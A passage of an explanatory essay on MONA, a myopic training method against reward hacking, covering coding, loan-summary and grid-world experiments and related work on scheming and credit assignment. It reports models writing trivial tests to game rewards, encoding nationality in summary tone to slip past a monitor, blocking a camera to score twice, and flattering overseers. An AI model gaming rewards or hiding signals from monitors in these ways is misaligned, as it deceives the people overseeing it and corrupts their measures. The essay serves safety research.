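After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Ten copies of a correct test earn full marks, and returning the list instead of sorting it saves eight characters, which raises the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model settled on a single repeated test and a program that returned a constant.

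As a made-up example, suppose that the model writes ten copies of an easy test half the time and ten varied tests the other half. All the tests are correct, and the program passes every easy test but only 60% of the varied ones. Without the length penalty, the credit for these tests is as follows.

| Tests | Test score × 0.1 | Program's reward | Ordinary advantage of the tests | MONA advantage of the tests |
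|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten copies of an easy one | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| ten varied ones | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under MONA, writing easier tests earns no credit for helping the program pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Farquhar and colleagues show these results as training curves, without percentages. Both models tried easy tests during training, so MONA didn't work merely by keeping the model from discovering them.

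An advantage of zero does not push the model toward varied tests either. The MONA model wrote reasonable tests mostly because it already tended to. The test score may even have slightly discouraged variety, because varied tests are harder to get right. For example, when the task was to capitalize the first and last letters of each word, the MONA model wrote a test that expected "is" to become "Is" instead of "IS". The scorer gave valid but incorrect tests 0.3, so a varied set with one wrong test in ten averages 0.93, compared with 1 for ten copies of a safe test. A shorter horizon can't remove this incentive because it lies within the first step. The incentive was evidently weak, since the MONA model still included edge cases such as single letters and strings of spaces.

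The prompts in this experiment also told the model not to write any reasoning, so the credit that ordinary training passed back reinforced bad tests directly, without any written plan to cheat.

### A loan summary that carried a signal

In the second experiment, which comes closer to deliberation, a model read a loan application, summarized the relevant facts and then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The summary prompt told it to think step by step. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

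A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded that, even though the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debt ratio as very low and an English applicant as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply.

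The MONA model reached about 0.4, and the swap did not affect it. MONA did not pass the reward for the decision back to the summary, so the summary got no credit for carrying a code. In the ordinary runs, that credit strengthened text because it helped a later step, and the monitor could not detect the text's purpose.

The monitor mattered less than its designers expected. In one run they accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality, probably because Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning it in such decisions.

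### Changing the horizon in a grid world

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has many more steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The agent can push a box in front of the camera first, then get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

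Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the values of an agent that does the task as intended. They computed these values exactly and sometimes added random noise. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward the current action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon that covers the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewards past this horizon get no weight, whereas rewards past the effective horizon of a discount factor still get some.

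With perfect approval, the agent did the task properly at a horizon of 1 but learned to block the camera at long horizons. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without cheating at a middle range of horizons. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, yet it cheated less than with very noisy approval. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The safe range therefore depends on how many steps a hack takes, which designers usually don't know in advance.

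Farquhar and colleagues ran these tests with value iteration, which computes the best policy for a small world directly. They also trained a neural network with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data released with the original code.

| Outcome | Ordinary PPO | MONA with PPO | Heath's best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
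| did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| neither | about 1% | 0.1% | about 88% |

Heath took the first two columns from the published results without rerunning the experiments, so they are not an independent replication. The last column is new. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the intended behavior and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions in place of exact approval.

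The best of these agents never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Its average return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 of an agent that uses up its 50 moves without scoring. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath also points out, an agent that cannot yet push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The design also assumes that someone can label cheating to train the second classifier, while MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognize cheating.

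In another PPO test, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in credit matters, because the agent already knew how to cheat, so the result can't be explained by a failure to discover the trick.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

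The approval must not depend on the action's real-world consequences, because it would then carry the later reward back to the step that caused it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to build the approval, from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| the overseer predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | the agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
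| the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | the overseer can be mistaken or fooled |
| a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | it may forecast a high reward without noting that it comes from a hack |
| the overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | the step can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| the agent finishes the task in a simulator | any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
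| the agent finishes the real task | same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers recommend the second method for most purposes and used it in their two language-model experiments. They tested a version of the fourth in the loan task by having a frozen model make the decision and using the reward for that decision as the approval. The model in training soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model detected it. Short-sighted training did not prevent this because the approval already included the outcome.

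VinePPO's estimates would belong in the last two rows, because they come from letting the current model finish the task.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer can see, step by step, why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which experts at first thought was a blunder. They prove that if the approval equals the value of each step under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent becomes optimal, but an overseer who could give such approval would already know how good every move was.

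The loss of performance is also hard to measure. If the reward is the designers' best available measure of success, MONA will almost always score worse on it, since it isn't maximizing the total. In the coding experiment, the researchers needed a second set of tests to show that MONA was better. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah present the method as one for settings where nobody trusts the reward. According to the paper, today's systems probably don't need it, because developers can still detect and patch most hacks.

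Overseers also make mistakes. In the discussion below the post, one reader asked whether an agent that uses a computer would just learn to please its judges. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The reply also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would reduce silly errors but make approval slightly less separate from outcomes.

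#### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that earn their reward within a single step. In some coding runs, the model wrote a program that checked for each of its test inputs and returned the expected answer. The length penalty made this a poor strategy, but a different reward could have made it the best one. Telling users what they want to hear and presenting a plan in a way that makes the overseer overrate it are also single-step hacks. According to the paper's theorem on incentives, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

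The protection therefore depends on how the designer divides the task. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that a single step can't do unacceptable harm. Most of the mathematics training described earlier has only one step, because the model writes its whole response before it receives any reply, so applying MONA to that training would change nothing.

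A commenter on the post suggested dividing long reasoning into smaller steps and having a human choose between two possible next steps, with AI debaters arguing for each. The human would mark down a leap that was correct but hard to follow. The commenter didn't report testing the idea.

### The span over which training rewards planning

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might behave well during training in order to gain power later, defines the incentivized episode as the span of time over which training penalizes a model for not optimizing. This span may differ from what a designer calls an episode, and MONA shortens it. In the coding task, most people would call the tests and the program together one episode. The incentivized episode covers both under ordinary training but only one at a time under MONA, even though the task looks the same.

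The incentivized episode limits the pressure from training, but it doesn't limit the model's goals. Training doesn't penalize a model for planning beyond the episode if those plans don't reduce its reward within it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this. A model might reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its later steps to some goal. The reward wouldn't encourage this, but the kind of model that does well in other ways might also be inclined to do it.

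#### Short-sightedness as a way of assigning credit

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that a learner can match rewards to actions only by making some assumption. It can divide experience into episodes and credit each reward to the actions in the same episode, or it can use a model of what causes what. In a reply to a comment, he calls the division into episodes a form of myopia. He conjectures, without much confidence, that any learning signal we can construct will encourage some kind of myopia.

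Demski changed his view slightly after a commenter on his essay proposed a version without episodes, in which the credit an action gets for a reward fades with time. He first called this a crude model in which nearby actions matter most, but came to see the fading weight as a measure of how much the learner values distant rewards.

On this view, the credit rule limits an agent's foresight, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. MONA combines both of Demski's options, using a very short episode to match rewards to actions and an overseer's model to judge what the action is good for. His essay also explains why the part that learns to act must be kept from influencing the part that judges, since it could otherwise corrupt the judging to make itself look good. MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence future judgments, but the agent can still gain from influencing the current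 one.

An older example in the essay resembles the problem of idle deliberation. In the 1970s, John Holland developed learning systems made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasites, gaining credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. One response was to stop assigning credit to individual rules and judge whole sets of them by their overall performance.

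#### Selection from outside

Judging a whole system by its overall performance can undo short-sighted training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a small test in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action gives more immediate reward but worsens the learner's situation at the next step. They tested whether the learner always chooses that action, as it should if it counts only immediate reward.

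Suppose a tempting action adds 1 to the current reward and subtracts 2 from the next one. With $\gamma = 0$, its advantage over the alternative is always +1, so the learner takes it every time and averages −1 per step. A learner that never takes it averages 0. If an outer process trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces those that earn the least total reward with copies of those that earn the most, it favors learners that avoid the action, even though no individual update counts a later reward.

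Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of this kind could lead learners to act for the sake of later rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. To prevent this, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer received the consequences of its own earlier actions.

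MONA has the same weak point whenever developers choose among trained models. In the coding task, models that wrote easy tests earned a higher measured return. A developer who trained ten models with MONA and kept the one with the highest measured return would be selecting for easy tests, and repeating this over many rounds would bring back the incentive that MONA removed. It is safer to compare models by their per-step rewards and approvals, or by an evaluation they can't influence.

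### Which planning goes unrewarded

The two-step version of the running example shows where MONA changes the credit for deliberation. The table gives the average credit for a passage in the first step, with ordinary training using only the final reward. Each passage that has an effect raises the chance of reward, or the approval, from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Passage in the first step | Ordinary training | MONA |
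|---|---|---|
| remark on grading that affects nothing | 0 | 0 |
| insight that the overseer recognizes | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| insight that the overseer does not recognize | +0.4 | 0 |
| preparation for a later hack that the overseer does not notice | +0.4 | 0 |
| the same preparation, if the overseer notices and objects | +0.4 | below 0 |
| argument that only makes the overseer overrate the step | 0 | +0.4 |
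| hack that earns its reward within the first step | not applicable | +0.4 |

MONA thus stops rewarding a plan whose benefit comes in a later step and whose purpose the overseer would not approve. Its main advantage over a monitor is that nobody has to spot the plan. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that a good idea the overseer doesn't understand gets zero credit, just as a hidden hack does. Planning that the overseer understands and likes still earns credit, for example when a model writes difficult tests first to expose its later mistakes.

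As with the idle remark under GRPO, giving a plan zero credit doesn't stop the model from making it if it already tends to. Reasoning about how the overseer will judge the current step can also earn credit in that step and then spread to planning for later steps.
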